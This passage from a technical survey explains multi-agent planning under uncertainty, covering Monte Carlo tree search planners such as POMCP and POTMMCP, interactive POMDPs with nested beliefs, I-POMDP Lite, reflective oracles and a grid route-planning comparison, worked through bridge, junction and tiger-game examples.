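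$$Q(ha) + c\, \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$

where $Q(ha)$ is the average return from action $a$ so far, $N(h)$ and $N(ha)$ count visits to the node and uses of the action, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. This rule is known as UCT. When the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree, the planner adds a node for it and estimates its value with a *rollout*, which plays on to the end with some simple policy. It then updates the averages along the path.

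The planner never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, but the agent types in the simulations that reach a node follow the posterior distribution. If 100 simulations wait at the first step on the bridge, and the other agent is equally likely to be courteous or pushy, then on average 50 simulations have a courteous agent, which yields in 45 of them, and 50 have a pushy agent, which yields in 5. Of the 50 simulations that reach "waited, saw a yield", 90% have a courteous agent, which is the posterior probability.

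This works only if each simulation keeps the same type throughout. If the planner drew a new type from the starting belief at every step, a yield would give no information about the next move. The planner would value crossing after a yield at 0, and its estimate of the value of waiting would converge to 1 even with more simulations. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026), which studies pursuit and evasion in orbit, describes a search with the same flaw as the fixed-belief MDP. At every step of a simulation, the search draws a new opponent policy uniformly from a short list, such as coasting or fleeing. Zhu and Lin's Monte Carlo planner also draws a new policy at each step, but it does so correctly, because it stores an updated belief at every node and draws from that.

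The constant $c$ has to suit the size of the rewards. On the bridge, if rollouts act at random at the second step, the estimated value of waiting is about −0.7, while the detour is worth 2. If that estimate didn't improve, a search with $c = \sqrt{2}$ would try waiting only about four times in a million simulations, too few to discover that crossing after a yield is worthwhile. If the planner first rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, it would try waiting well over a thousand times.

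Silver and Veness ran POMCP on a version of Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states. They report strong performance even when the planner had no prior knowledge of the game, and better results with less search when they gave it a little prior knowledge.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) lists several descendants. POMCPOW (2018) limits how fast a node gains new observation branches, so that simulations return to existing branches even when observations almost never repeat. DESPOT and AdaOPS search a smaller tree over a fixed set of sampled scenarios and prune it using upper and lower bounds on the value. These planners need no training, but their rollout policies and bounds limit the quality of their search. BetaZero (2024) instead guides the search with trained networks.

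*SkyNet* (2026) avoids explicit beliefs. It adapts MuZero, which searches with a learned model of the game, by training the network to also predict the outcome, so that its internal state has to reflect what the planner can't see. The search stays the same. This takes less computation than maintaining a belief, but as with the history-based networks in the previous section, there is no explicit belief to check against the record.

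### Searching with a library of policies

POMCP wastes much of its time on poor actions and on rollouts. Schwartz and colleagues address both problems in POTMMCP (Partially Observable Type-based Meta Monte-Carlo Planning). Each particle in its search holds a state, a type and the other agents' private history, and a library of existing policies guides the search.

To use the library, the planner needs to know which of its own policies does well against which type. Before play, Schwartz and colleagues simulate 1,000 episodes for every pairing and record the average payoffs $U(\pi, \theta)$ in a table. The *meta-policy* then chooses policy $\pi$ against type $\theta$ with probability

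$$\sigma(\pi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{U(\pi, \theta)/\tau}}{\sum_{\tilde\pi} e^{U(\tilde\pi, \theta)/\tau}}.$$

The choice is nearly always the policy with the highest payoff when $\tau$ is small, and almost random when $\tau$ is large. With neural-network policies, each episode takes less than a second, and adding a policy to the library requires computing only the payoffs that involve it. A rule that mapped beliefs to policies would guide the search better, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that finding one is as hard as the original planning problem.

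The search chooses actions with a rule known as PUCT, which maximises

$$Q(ha) + c \left[ (1 - \lambda)\, P(a \mid h) + \frac{\lambda}{|A|} \right] \frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1 + N(ha)}.$$

Here $P(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the library policies give to $a$, averaged over the simulations that have visited the node. The $\lambda$ term gives every action some chance. Earlier planners that used PUCT computed $P$ once, when they created the node. POTMMCP keeps updating it, because a new node contains a single particle, which is a poor estimate of the belief there. As visits accumulate, $P$ approaches the mixture of library policies that suits the true posterior.

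In the bridge example, the library contains a bold policy, which crosses whenever it can, and a cautious one, which always takes the detour. In the payoff table, the bold policy gets 8 against courteous agents and −8 against pushy ones, and the cautious policy gets 2 against both. With $\tau$ close to zero, the meta-policy pairs bold with courteous and cautious with pushy. The example uses Schwartz and colleagues' settings of $c = 1.25$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and rescales returns from $[-11, 10]$ to $[0, 1]$.

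Suppose that after ten simulations, half of them with each type, the planner has crossed four times for an average of 0, taken the detour five times for 2, and waited once, which returned 1. The eleventh simulation might then go as follows:

1. The planner draws a particle from its belief. It holds step 1, a courteous agent and an empty history.
2. The meta-policy picks the bold policy for this simulation, since the particle's agent is courteous.
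3. At the first node, $P$ is 0.5 for crossing, 0.5 for the detour and 0 for waiting. PUCT gives crossing a score of 0.853, the detour 0.894 and waiting 0.901, so the planner waits.
4. The simulated agent acts by its own policy and yields. The planner pays 1 and reaches the history "waited, saw a yield".
5. This history isn't in the tree yet, so the planner adds it, with the bold policy's action probabilities as the first value of $P$. It doesn't play on to the end. It asks the bold policy's value function, which training has fitted to courteous agents, and gets 8.
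6. The return from waiting is $-1 + 8 = 7$. The average for waiting becomes $(1 + 7)/2 = 4$, and the planner adds the particle to the new node.

The average of 4 is the QMDP value, because the meta-policy picks the best reply to the particle's type, which the real planner doesn't know. Schwartz and Kurniawati acknowledge in an earlier version of the work that the meta-policy in effect assumes the planner knows the other agent's policy after one step, which can make a greedy version overconfident.

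Further simulations correct the estimate. About one in ten simulations that reach "waited, saw a yield" has a pushy agent, so crossing there averages 6.4 rather than 8, and the value of waiting moves towards 3.2. Each new layer of the tree moves the optimistic estimates one step further into the future.

The example also shows why the $\lambda$ term matters. Neither policy in the library ever waits, so $P$ assigns zero probability to waiting, which is the best action here. Without $\lambda$, nothing would lead the search to try it.

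When time runs out, the planner takes the action it has tried most often. After the real observation, it keeps the matching branch as the new tree and uses that branch's particles as the new belief, adding more particles by rejection sampling.

### What the convergence result guarantees

Each simulation stops at the depth where $\gamma^{\text{depth}}$ falls below a cutoff $\varepsilon$. Schwartz and colleagues prove that with enough simulations the value at the top of the tree converges to within $\varepsilon/(1 - \gamma)$ of the Bayes-optimal value.

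The proof shows that any plan has the same value in the POSG, given the types and the prior, as in the POMDP over triples, and that simulations started from a triple drawn from the current belief produce each of the planner's histories with the same probability as that POMDP. Silver and Veness's convergence argument for POMCP therefore carries over, once a known result about PUCT replaces the one about UCT. Convergence requires a large enough $c$ and a positive probability for every action, which any $\lambda$ above zero ensures.

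With the experimental settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the margin is 1, equal to the reward a driver in the tests gets for reaching its destination. The margin matters less than its size suggests, because the cutoff applies only after 459 steps and the test episodes end after at most 100.

The assumptions about the belief matter more. The optimum depends on the list of types and the prior, and the search starts from a particle filter's approximation to the belief. If no particles of the true type remain, more simulations only bring the search closer to the best action for the wrong belief.

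### How much the search gained

Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP on three grid problems in which agents see only part of the map. In the first, drivers must reach their destinations without crashing. In the second, an evader tries to reach a safe place before a pursuer spots it. In the third, two or four predators must cooperate to catch prey, and the four-predator version has about $10^{14}$ states. Each problem had four or five candidate types, all neural networks. For the driving and pursuit problems, Schwartz and colleagues trained the networks in a chain, each as a best response to the one before. The predator networks came from five separate runs of self-play.

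POTMMCP had between 0.1 and 20 seconds to plan each step. Its main competitor, I-POMCP-PF, maintained its belief in the same way but searched with UCT. With equal time, POTMMCP earned higher returns in every problem. At 20 seconds it searched about 13 steps deep, compared with about 5 for I-POMCP-PF. In two problems it matched a benchmark that had access to the other agent's policy and played the best reply in the library.

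I-POMCP-PF did worse when Schwartz and colleagues replaced its random rollouts with the library's value functions. They explain that rewards in these problems are rare, so the value functions often rate two actions almost equally, perhaps differing only by one factor of $\gamma$. Simulation noise hides such a small difference from UCT, while PUCT is already biased towards the action that the library prefers. However, this bias also means that PUCT takes longer to overcome a bad library policy.

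In the earlier version, Schwartz and Kurniawati removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed. One variant kept a belief and followed the meta-policy's mixture without searching. This alone improved results a lot in the predator problem, because a predator mainly has to work out which team it has joined and act like a member. In the driving, pursuit and food-collecting problems, it did no better than ignoring the belief, and sometimes worse. The bridge example suggests why. At even odds, mixing the best replies to each type scores lower than always taking the detour, as with the mixed sub-policies in the previous section. Adding a one-step search helped in the food-collecting and pursuit problems, and the full tree did best overall when it had enough time. The gains were largest for the evader, whose early choice of path decides much of what happens later.

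Using a meta-policy mattered more than which one was used. A moderately greedy version, with $\tau = 0.25$, had the highest average return, but its lead over the greedy and uniform versions was not statistically significant. Searching with the best single library policy did about as well as searching with the meta-policy. Searching with the worst did much worse, and there was no obvious way to tell the best from the worst beforehand. Performance barely depended on $\lambda$, probably because these libraries already contained good replies to most types, unlike the two policies on the bridge.

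With 15 candidate types, POTMMCP still improved with planning time and did significantly better than the meta-policy alone. The time per simulation doesn't grow with the number of types, since each simulation uses only one. POTMMCP had more trouble when the other agents used policies outside the list. Schwartz and colleagues trained new policies by the same method with a different random seed, and POTMMCP's returns fell significantly, though they remained above those of I-POMCP-PF. Changing the seed is a mild test, so an unfamiliar agent's policy could well lower returns further.

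### Looking further ahead

Even a search 13 steps deep is short for some tasks. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, observe that most online planners try every action at every belief they sample, and tend to do badly when a good choice depends on events more than about 15 steps away. Their remedy also starts from an existing policy, called the reference policy $\bar\pi$, and penalises the planner for departing from it. The best action probabilities then have a formula,

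$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid b)\, e^{\eta Q(b, a)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how weak the penalty is and $Q$ is the value of the action with later penalties included. The planner can estimate this by sampling actions from the reference policy, without having to compare all of them.

However, the penalty changes the problem. On the bridge at even odds, with a reference policy that picks each action with probability 1/3, the planner waits only 50% of the time and takes the detour 44% of the time when $\eta = 1$. When $\eta = 10$, the penalty is weak and the planner almost always waits.

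Liang and colleagues use a fast motion planner to generate sequences of moves as the reference policy's actions. In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks that needed up to 3,000 steps of lookahead, their planner succeeded more often than the others they tested, in some cases several times as often. In a scenario with a moving pedestrian, it was the only planner that avoided the pedestrian and reached the goal.

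## When the other agents also model the planner

The courteous and pushy agents on the bridge ignore the planner, but many real drivers yield or go depending on what they expect the other driver to do. In the junction game from the first section, a driver gets 3 for going while the other waits, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait and −10 for a crash. A driver who thinks the planner will go with probability $q$ expects $3 - 13q$ from going and $q$ from waiting, so it goes only if $q$ is below 3/14, or about 0.21. A driver who puts $q$ at 0.1 will look pushy and one who puts it at 0.3 will look courteous, even if they have the same preferences.

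A planner that understands this can predict the driver better and influence it, since inching forward raises $q$. But the driver's estimate of $q$ depends on what it thinks the planner believes about the driver, so the planner needs beliefs about the driver's beliefs.

### The interactive POMDP

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi defined the standard model of this situation, the *interactive POMDP*, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Its hidden state, called an *interactive state*, pairs the physical state $s$ with a model of the other agent. There are two classes of model:

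- A *subintentional* model is a rule for acting that involves no goals, such as choosing at random or following a finite-state controller.
- An *intentional* model consists of the agent's current belief and its *frame*: its actions, observations and rewards, the probabilities it uses for transitions and observations, and how it weighs rewards over time.

The planner assumes that an agent with an intentional model acts optimally given its belief. It solves that agent's decision problem to predict its action, and if several actions are optimal, it gives them equal probability.

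A frame and a starting belief together determine a policy, so they correspond to one type in the sense used so far. The agent's current belief $b'$ replaces its private history $h'$ because it summarises everything in that history that affects the agent's later choices.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make two assumptions. *Model non-manipulability* means that no agent's action directly changes another agent's model, so the planner can change the other driver's beliefs only by doing something the driver can observe. *Model non-observability* means that no agent can directly see another's model. The agent in an earlier example that held a copy of the planner's program breaks this assumption. Under both assumptions, the transition and observation probabilities depend only on the physical state and the actions. If the planner can dazzle the other driver with its headlights, the designer can add "dazzled"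 to the physical state.

If each agent has beliefs about the other's beliefs without end, no program can compute the belief update exactly in general. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the depth of nesting. A *level-0* agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else's actions as noise. A *level-1* agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 and subintentional models of the other agent, and so on. The designer solves the levels from the bottom up. A level-0 agent faces an ordinary POMDP, and its solution gives the action probabilities needed to solve the level-1 problem.

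At the junction, a level-0 driver that expects the other to go half the time waits. A level-1 driver that expects to meet a level-0 driver goes, a level-2 driver that expects to meet a level-1 driver waits, and the choice keeps alternating with each level. Deeper reasoning therefore isn't always better. A level-3 driver that is sure it faces a level-2 driver goes, and it will crash if the other driver is actually level 1, because both go. It can reduce this risk by spreading its belief over all the lower levels, but that belief can't include its own level or any above it.

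If the planner considers at most $M$ models at each level, a problem with $l$ levels requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. Ten models and three levels give about 1,000 POMDPs, each of which can be hard to solve on its own. However, an exact solution to a POMDP covers every belief, so models with the same frame that differ only in their beliefs can share one solution.

### Updating a belief about a belief

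The planner updates its belief in two steps. In the *prediction* step, it considers each action $a'$ that the other agent might have taken and each observation $o'$ that the other agent might then have made:

$$\hat b_{a'}(s^+, \theta, b'^+) = \sum_{s,\, b'} b(s, \theta, b')\, \pi_\theta(a' \mid b')\, T(s^+ \mid s, a, a') \sum_{o'} Z'(o' \mid s^+, a, a')\, \mathbb{1}\big[b'^+ = U_\theta(b', a', o')\big].$$

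Here $\theta$ is the other agent's frame, $U_\theta$ is that agent's own belief update, and $Z'$ gives the probabilities of its observations. The last factor is 1 if the observation $o'$ would move the other agent's belief from $b'$ to $b'^+$, and 0 otherwise. In the *correction* step, the planner weights these predictions by the probability of its own observation $o$:

$$b^+(s^+, \theta, b'^+) \propto \sum_{a'} Z(o \mid s^+, a, a')\, \hat b_{a'}(s^+, \theta, b'^+).$$

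Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-agent version of the tiger game. The payoffs (10 for the prize door, −100 for the tiger's door and −1 for listening) and the 85% accurate growls are the same as before. Each agent receives payoffs only for its own actions. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side before the next step. An agent that listens also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence, which indicates which door, if any, the other agent opened. The correct sound has probability 0.9, and each of the other two has probability 0.05.

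Suppose the planner believes the tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and knows that the other agent believes this too. The other agent will therefore listen, and one growl will move its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85 or 0.15. The planner also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

| Tiger | Other agent's belief in "left" | After prediction | After correction |
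|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The planner is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and gives probability 0.745 to the other agent also thinking the left is more likely. If both listen again and the planner hears another growl from the left, it becomes 97% sure that the tiger is there. It also gives probability 0.70 to the other agent having heard two growls from the left. An agent with that evidence and one step remaining opens the right-hand door, so the planner can predict that move.

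### What the planner gains

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this planner, which is at level 1, with one that treats the other agent as noise, assuming it opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8 at every step. These probabilities come from a level-0 agent with one step left, which opens a door only when it is more than 90% sure which one is safe. If every belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely, such an agent opens each door a tenth of the time.

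With one step left, the two planners have the same value function, because the other agent can only move the tiger, and it does so after the planner has chosen.

With two steps left, an agent has more reason to listen first. Solving the level-0 problem shows that it now opens a door only when it is more than about 95.5% sure where the tiger is. A planner that knows nothing about the other agent's beliefs should therefore expect that agent to listen with probability 0.91 instead of 0.8. The tiger is then more likely to stay where it is, so a growl is more useful. If the planner is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, its best plan is to listen and open the right-hand door after a growl from the left. The level-1 planner values this plan at 2.96, and the planner with the noise model values it at 2.03.

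Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi present the gap between such value functions as the advantage of modelling the other agent, but part of the gap is only a difference in forecasts. At a belief of 0.85, both planners follow the same plan and earn the same reward. Their choices differ noticeably only when they are between about 95.5% and 96.9% sure of the tiger's location. In that range, the planner that treats the other agent as noise opens a door at once, while the level-1 planner listens first and earns up to about 1.2 more.

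With three steps left, the planner can also use what the other agent has probably learned. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi consider a planner that starts with no information about the other agent's belief, then hears one growl from the left and no creak. They calculate that the other agent will listen at the next step with probability 0.966, open the right-hand door with probability 0.025 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.009. The noise model still gives 0.8 for listening and 0.1 for each door.

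The 0.966 figure is probably too high. After hearing a growl from the left, the other agent has a belief between 0.47 and 0.97, and it opens the right-hand door if that belief is above about 0.955. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe the planner's distribution over this range as flat, which would put under 4% of it above 0.955. But Bayes' rule concentrates beliefs towards the upper end. Any agent that started between 0.86 and 0.955 ends above the threshold, and about a tenth of the agents that listened started in that range. This correction lowers the probability that the other agent listens to about 0.90, which is still a better prediction than 0.8, though by a smaller margin.

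Creaks are also more useful to a planner that models the other agent. A creak suggests that the tiger has moved, so the planner should discard the growls it has heard. It also suggests that the other agent has returned to even odds and will listen for the next two steps. Two matching growls are then enough for the planner to open a door, even if they contradict its original belief.

### Convergence and convexity

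Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that value iteration converges to a unique solution from any bounded starting point in interactive POMDPs with finite nesting, as it does in ordinary POMDPs. The proof uses the contraction argument from the previous section and requires a discount factor below 1. The number of iterations needed to guarantee a given accuracy is the same as for an ordinary POMDP, but each iteration takes much more computation because the hidden state is larger.

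The second property is that the value function is piecewise linear and convex for any finite number of steps. The induction works as it did for fixed types, because the probabilities in the Bayes denominator cancel again. Both proofs rely on the finite nesting, which lets the designer solve the lower levels first. In any interactive state, the other agent's action probabilities are then fixed and don't depend on the planner's belief.

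Each alpha vector now has one entry for every interactive state. In the tiger game, the other agent's belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so each vector is a pair of functions of that belief, one for each position of the tiger. Convexity therefore doesn't make the problem small enough to solve.

### Merging models that behave alike

Different beliefs often lead to the same behaviour, and the planner doesn't need to tell such beliefs apart. Two models are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same action probabilities after every possible future history. In the two-agent tiger game with two steps left, every belief of a level-0 agent leads to one of five plans:

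| Other agent's belief in "left" | Its plan | Probability if all beliefs are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.045 | Open the left door, then listen | 0.045 |
| 0.045 to 0.358 | Listen, then open the left door after a growl from the right, otherwise listen | 0.313 |
| 0.358 to 0.642 | Listen twice | 0.284 |
| 0.642 to 0.955 | Listen, then open the right door after a growl from the left, otherwise listen | 0.313 |
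| Above 0.955 | Open the right door, then listen | 0.045 |

The planner can replace the continuum of beliefs with these five plans without loss, which gives an ordinary POMDP with five types and a prior, like the ones in earlier sections. So when the number of steps is finite, nested beliefs fit into the same kind of decision process, and they let the designer derive the candidate policies and the prior from assumptions about what the other agent wants and knows.

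In 2006, Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz solved interactive POMDPs exactly by merging behaviourally equivalent models, meaning models that lead the other agent to the same plan. The computation this saves depends on the number of distinct plans that remain, which can grow quickly as the number of steps increases.

### Approximate methods

The interactive particle filter samples at every level of nesting, so it doesn't have to list all the interactive states. But Hoang and Low point out that the number of possible plans still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that it isn't clear how to combine particles with point-based value iteration.

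*Interactive point-based value iteration* has the opposite weakness. It limits the number of plans by backing up values only at chosen beliefs, but it must list every belief that the other agent could reach. One of Hoang and Low's test games, with 10 physical states, 3 actions and 8 observations, had 66,110 interactive states when planning two steps ahead and 1,587,010 when planning three, where the program ran out of memory. Each extra step multiplied the number by about 24, because the other agent can take any of 3 actions and then receive any of 8 observations.

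Hoang and Low's alternative, *I-POMDP Lite*, assumes that the other agent can see the physical state and believes that the planner can too. The other agent then needs no belief about the state, and its policy is a table with one row per state. I-POMDP Lite computes this table with a *nested MDP*. At level 0, an agent plays a best response to random actions. At level $k$, it plays a best response to a mixture of levels 0 to $k-1$, with equal weights if the designer has no better information. Each level needs only one solution per agent, so the computation grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. The planner still has a belief about the physical state, and solves a POMDP in which the other agent follows the predicted mixture.

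With the junction payoffs and equal weights, drivers at levels 1, 5 and 10 go, and those at the other levels up to 10 wait. As more levels are added, the share that go approaches 3/14, the probability of going in the randomised equilibrium from the first section.

Hoang and Low tested I-POMDP Lite in zero-sum games of 40 stages and averaged the results over 1,000 games. They used one opponent that saw the state only partly, as the full interactive POMDP assumes, and another that saw it exactly, as I-POMDP Lite assumes.

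| Planner | Steps of lookahead | Reward against the partly informed opponent | Reward against the fully informed opponent | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 s |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 s |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 s |

I-POMDP Lite did better even against the opponent that suited the other planner. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to its longer lookahead and partly to the two opponents behaving alike when sensors are fairly accurate. I-POMDP Lite lost little performance by overestimating what the opponent could see, but the other planner lost a lot by underestimating it. The games were small, and both opponents reasoned only at level 0, so the results don't show how either method would do against an opponent that models the planner.

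Unlike the full I-POMDP, I-POMDP Lite never updates its weights on the levels, so the planner doesn't learn which level the other agent uses, however long they interact. The planner treats uncertainty about the level as the fixed-belief MDP treats uncertainty about the type, so it has no reason to take actions just to find out the level.

Hoang and Low give an upper bound on the loss from a wrong prediction that is proportional to the largest error in any action's predicted probability. This bound, like Oliehoek and Amato's, is loose. In the game above, with a discount factor of 0.95, it exceeds the largest possible return unless every predicted probability is within about 0.0004 of its true value.

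### Many agents, and learned beliefs

Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint models and joint actions. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015), the best earlier method handled five agents in total. The paper's method takes about six hours to plan for police facing more than 1,000 protesters at three sites.

The method relies on the police needing to know only how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters take each action, not which ones. If 1,000 people of one kind each have three actions, there are about $10^{477}$ joint actions but only 501,501 possible sets of counts. The method also ignores actions that don't matter in the present situation, such as movement between two other sites, and stores a separate belief about each protester, given the physical state. But Sonu and colleagues model the protesters as finite-state machines,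 so only the police plan.

*NestRL* (2026) keeps the levels of reasoning but drops the explicit beliefs. The designer trains a policy at each level against a fixed set of policies from the level below, without giving it the partner's identity. A network compresses the history of the interaction into a short list of numbers, which the policy uses in place of the nested belief. This avoids solving $M^l$ POMDPs. The method is meant for AI systems that work with people who adapt to them, but the candidates still don't include partners that reason at a higher level than any in training.

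### Two planners that try to include each other

Every method with levels has this limitation. If two agents both reason at level 2, each wrongly believes that the other is at level 1 or below. Removing the levels would require a set of candidate policies that contains the best replies to beliefs over that same set, which is the grain-of-truth condition from an earlier section.

Small sets of candidate policies usually fail this test. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. One, the matcher, wins a round if the choices agree, and the other wins if they differ. Each believes that the other will play either "always heads" or "always tails". After the first round, each is sure which it faces. From then on, the matcher repeats the other player's first choice, and the other player does the opposite of the matcher's first choice. Both policies depend on the first round, so neither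 is "always heads" or "always tails", and each player has given probability zero to the other's actual policy. The designer can add these two policies to the candidates, but the best replies to the larger set may again fall outside it.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proved that in many infinitely repeated games, if both players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough to satisfy a condition called neutrality, each will choose a policy that the other was certain it would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the result, showing that for a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once: the players can learn to predict the candidate policies, their best replies are themselves candidates, and the set of candidates is diverse.

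Computability is another obstacle. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite a 1996 proof by Nachbar and Zame that an agent whose policy a computer can carry out may be unable to play optimally against others. They explain that to play optimally, the agent would have to model the other agent's model of it, which leads to the same kind of self-reference as the halting problem.

These results don't rule out learning altogether. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) points out that for play to converge to an equilibrium, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every policy in the set. Norman shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

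### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every player access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle.

This seems to lead to a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold $p$, which is one half here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent.

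The oracle can also find a best reply. Suppose a player has two actions whose values, between 0 and 1, are $V_1$ and $V_2$. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_1 - V_2 + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If the first action is better, the oracle must answer yes. If the actions are equally good, it may answer at random. In the heads-or-tails game, if each player knows the other's policy, the only consistent solution is for both to choose heads half the time. They gain nothing by randomising, and do so because the oracle breaks ties at random.

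A program needs only the oracle to compute a best reply, so best replies stay within the set of policies that such programs can carry out. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all the players know the rules of a repeated game and start with suitable priors over this set, their play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. They also correct the claim by Leike and colleagues that each player must know the others are Bayesian.

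The players must all use the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. At the junction, "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" are both consistent solutions, and when the drivers know each other's policies, the oracle determines which one they follow. A shared oracle therefore serves partly as a rule of the road. If two companies' cars approximated different oracles, they could still disagree about who goes first.

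The result also depends on the players knowing the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players don't know that they are playing heads or tails. The matcher plays heads, heads, tails over and over, while the other player always plays heads and so wins only a third of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its policy. But each player's prior gives high probability to earning nothing ever again if it deviates, so neither tries.

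They show that *Thompson sampling* solves this problem. A Thompson sampler draws one candidate at random from its belief, plays the best response to it for a while and then draws again. This makes it experiment enough to learn. If all the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1, even when they start without knowing the game. But a Thompson sampler doesn't maximise its expected return, and in a short encounter it can earn much less than the maximum. On the two-step bridge at even odds, it would never wait, and like the earlier mixture of sub-policies it would earn 1 on average instead of 3.2.

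## Choosing between solving in advance and replanning

According to *DESPOT* (2016), a paper on planning by search, the main weakness of solving in advance is that it must prepare for every belief, and the main weakness of replanning is that it must finish before the next move. Only replanning is feasible in extremely large problems, according to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024).

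Designers can also combine solving in advance with replanning. A survey, *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), recommends computing a rough policy in advance and using it to guide a search during play. The search can then look fewer steps ahead, and total computing time can fall greatly.

The designer has to decide separately when to compute the plan and whether to count the value of learning, because the first choice doesn't determine the second. QMDP solves its MDPs in advance and ignores what an action reveals, while POMCP replans at every step and takes that information into account.

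Replanning can correct a mistake only if the situation still allows it. On the bridge, an unnecessary wait loses 1 and leaves every option open. Taking the detour and crossing both end the encounter, so replanning cannot recover the 6 given up by taking the detour when the other agent is courteous, or the 10 given up by crossing when it is pushy.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes the theory of irreversible costs as limited, perhaps because it is unclear how an agent can learn about an action without trying it. The most common approach lets the agent ask for help, but the agent must then decide when to ask. Bayesian inference is a popular way to decide, but it works only if the prior contains the true model, or something close to it, and the agent can compute the posterior. A planner with an incomplete list of types fails the first condition, so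 it may not recognize the danger of actions it can't take back.

### Route planning with up to 50 agents

Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on their grid maps, where each agent travels to a goal that the planner can't see. The planner gets a reward for arriving and a penalty for any collision. The maps held 2, 4, 20 or 50 agents, and the number of game states ranged from 930 to about 5 × 10¹⁴⁵. Each result averages 500 to 1,500 trips.

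The planners faced three groups of agents:

- goal-directed agents, some of which ignored everyone else, some of which sometimes moved at random, and some of which avoided collisions;
- chasing agents, which sometimes headed for the planner instead of their own goals;
- copies of the planner itself, a test known as self-play.

The planner's list has no chasing types, so the chasing agents show what happens when the list is wrong.

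The 13 planners were:

- three that use no learned beliefs about the others: one that takes the shortest path and ignores everybody, a *safe agent*, and an enhanced safe agent that also drives around agents that have stopped;
- two fixed-belief planners, one of which updates its belief and replans;
- two versions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with and without belief updates, and a third planner that adds a search to it;
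- two that follow an equilibrium path for destinations sampled from the belief, and three that use such paths to guide a search, one exhaustive and two Monte Carlo (with UCT and with PUCT).

A safe agent considers every move the agents around it could make next and rules out any move of its own that could end in a collision. Of the remaining moves, it takes the one that leaves the shortest path to its goal.

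The exact POMDP solution and QMDP were too slow for repeated trials. On the 3 × 3 map described earlier, solving the POMDP took two hours and saved one step compared with QMDP, which took 0.4 seconds, and two steps compared with the fixed-belief planners.

Solving in advance probably requires less time than those two hours. The map has about 70 game states and at most nine possible destinations, or roughly 650 hidden states. HSVI, the point-based solver described earlier, handled a problem with 12,545 hidden states. Zhu and Lin looked for an exact solution with a general-purpose solver and did not test a point-based one.

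On larger maps, the planning times, in seconds per plan, were:

| Planner | 8 × 8, 2 agents | 12 × 12, 2 agents | 12 × 12, 4 agents | 18 × 18, 20 agents | 32 × 32, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Equilibrium path | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Fixed-belief MDP | 3.4 | 111 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Exhaustive search | 77 | 78 | 37 | too slow | too slow |
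| Monte Carlo search (PUCT) | 3.9 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 32 | 219 |

The last column comes from a row that Zhu and Lin label "Random", which appears to be the 50-agent map. The exhaustive search was faster with four agents than with two because, for four agents, Zhu and Lin reduced it from two levels to one and sampled the outcomes.

The fixed-belief planner that replans was the first to become impractical, on the 12 × 12 map with two agents, because each move would have taken nearly two minutes. The version that plans once became impractical at four agents, where there are about 55 million states, and the exhaustive search at 20 agents. The trained policy took about two millionths of a second per move, but Zhu and Lin trained it only for the two-agent maps. They say it is still hard to train one policy that works immediately on any map.

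On the 8 × 8 map, QMDP needed 51 seconds of computation before play and almost none afterwards, while the fixed-belief planner needed 3.4 seconds for every move. QMDP therefore takes less total computing time once play lasts more than 15 moves, or about three trips.

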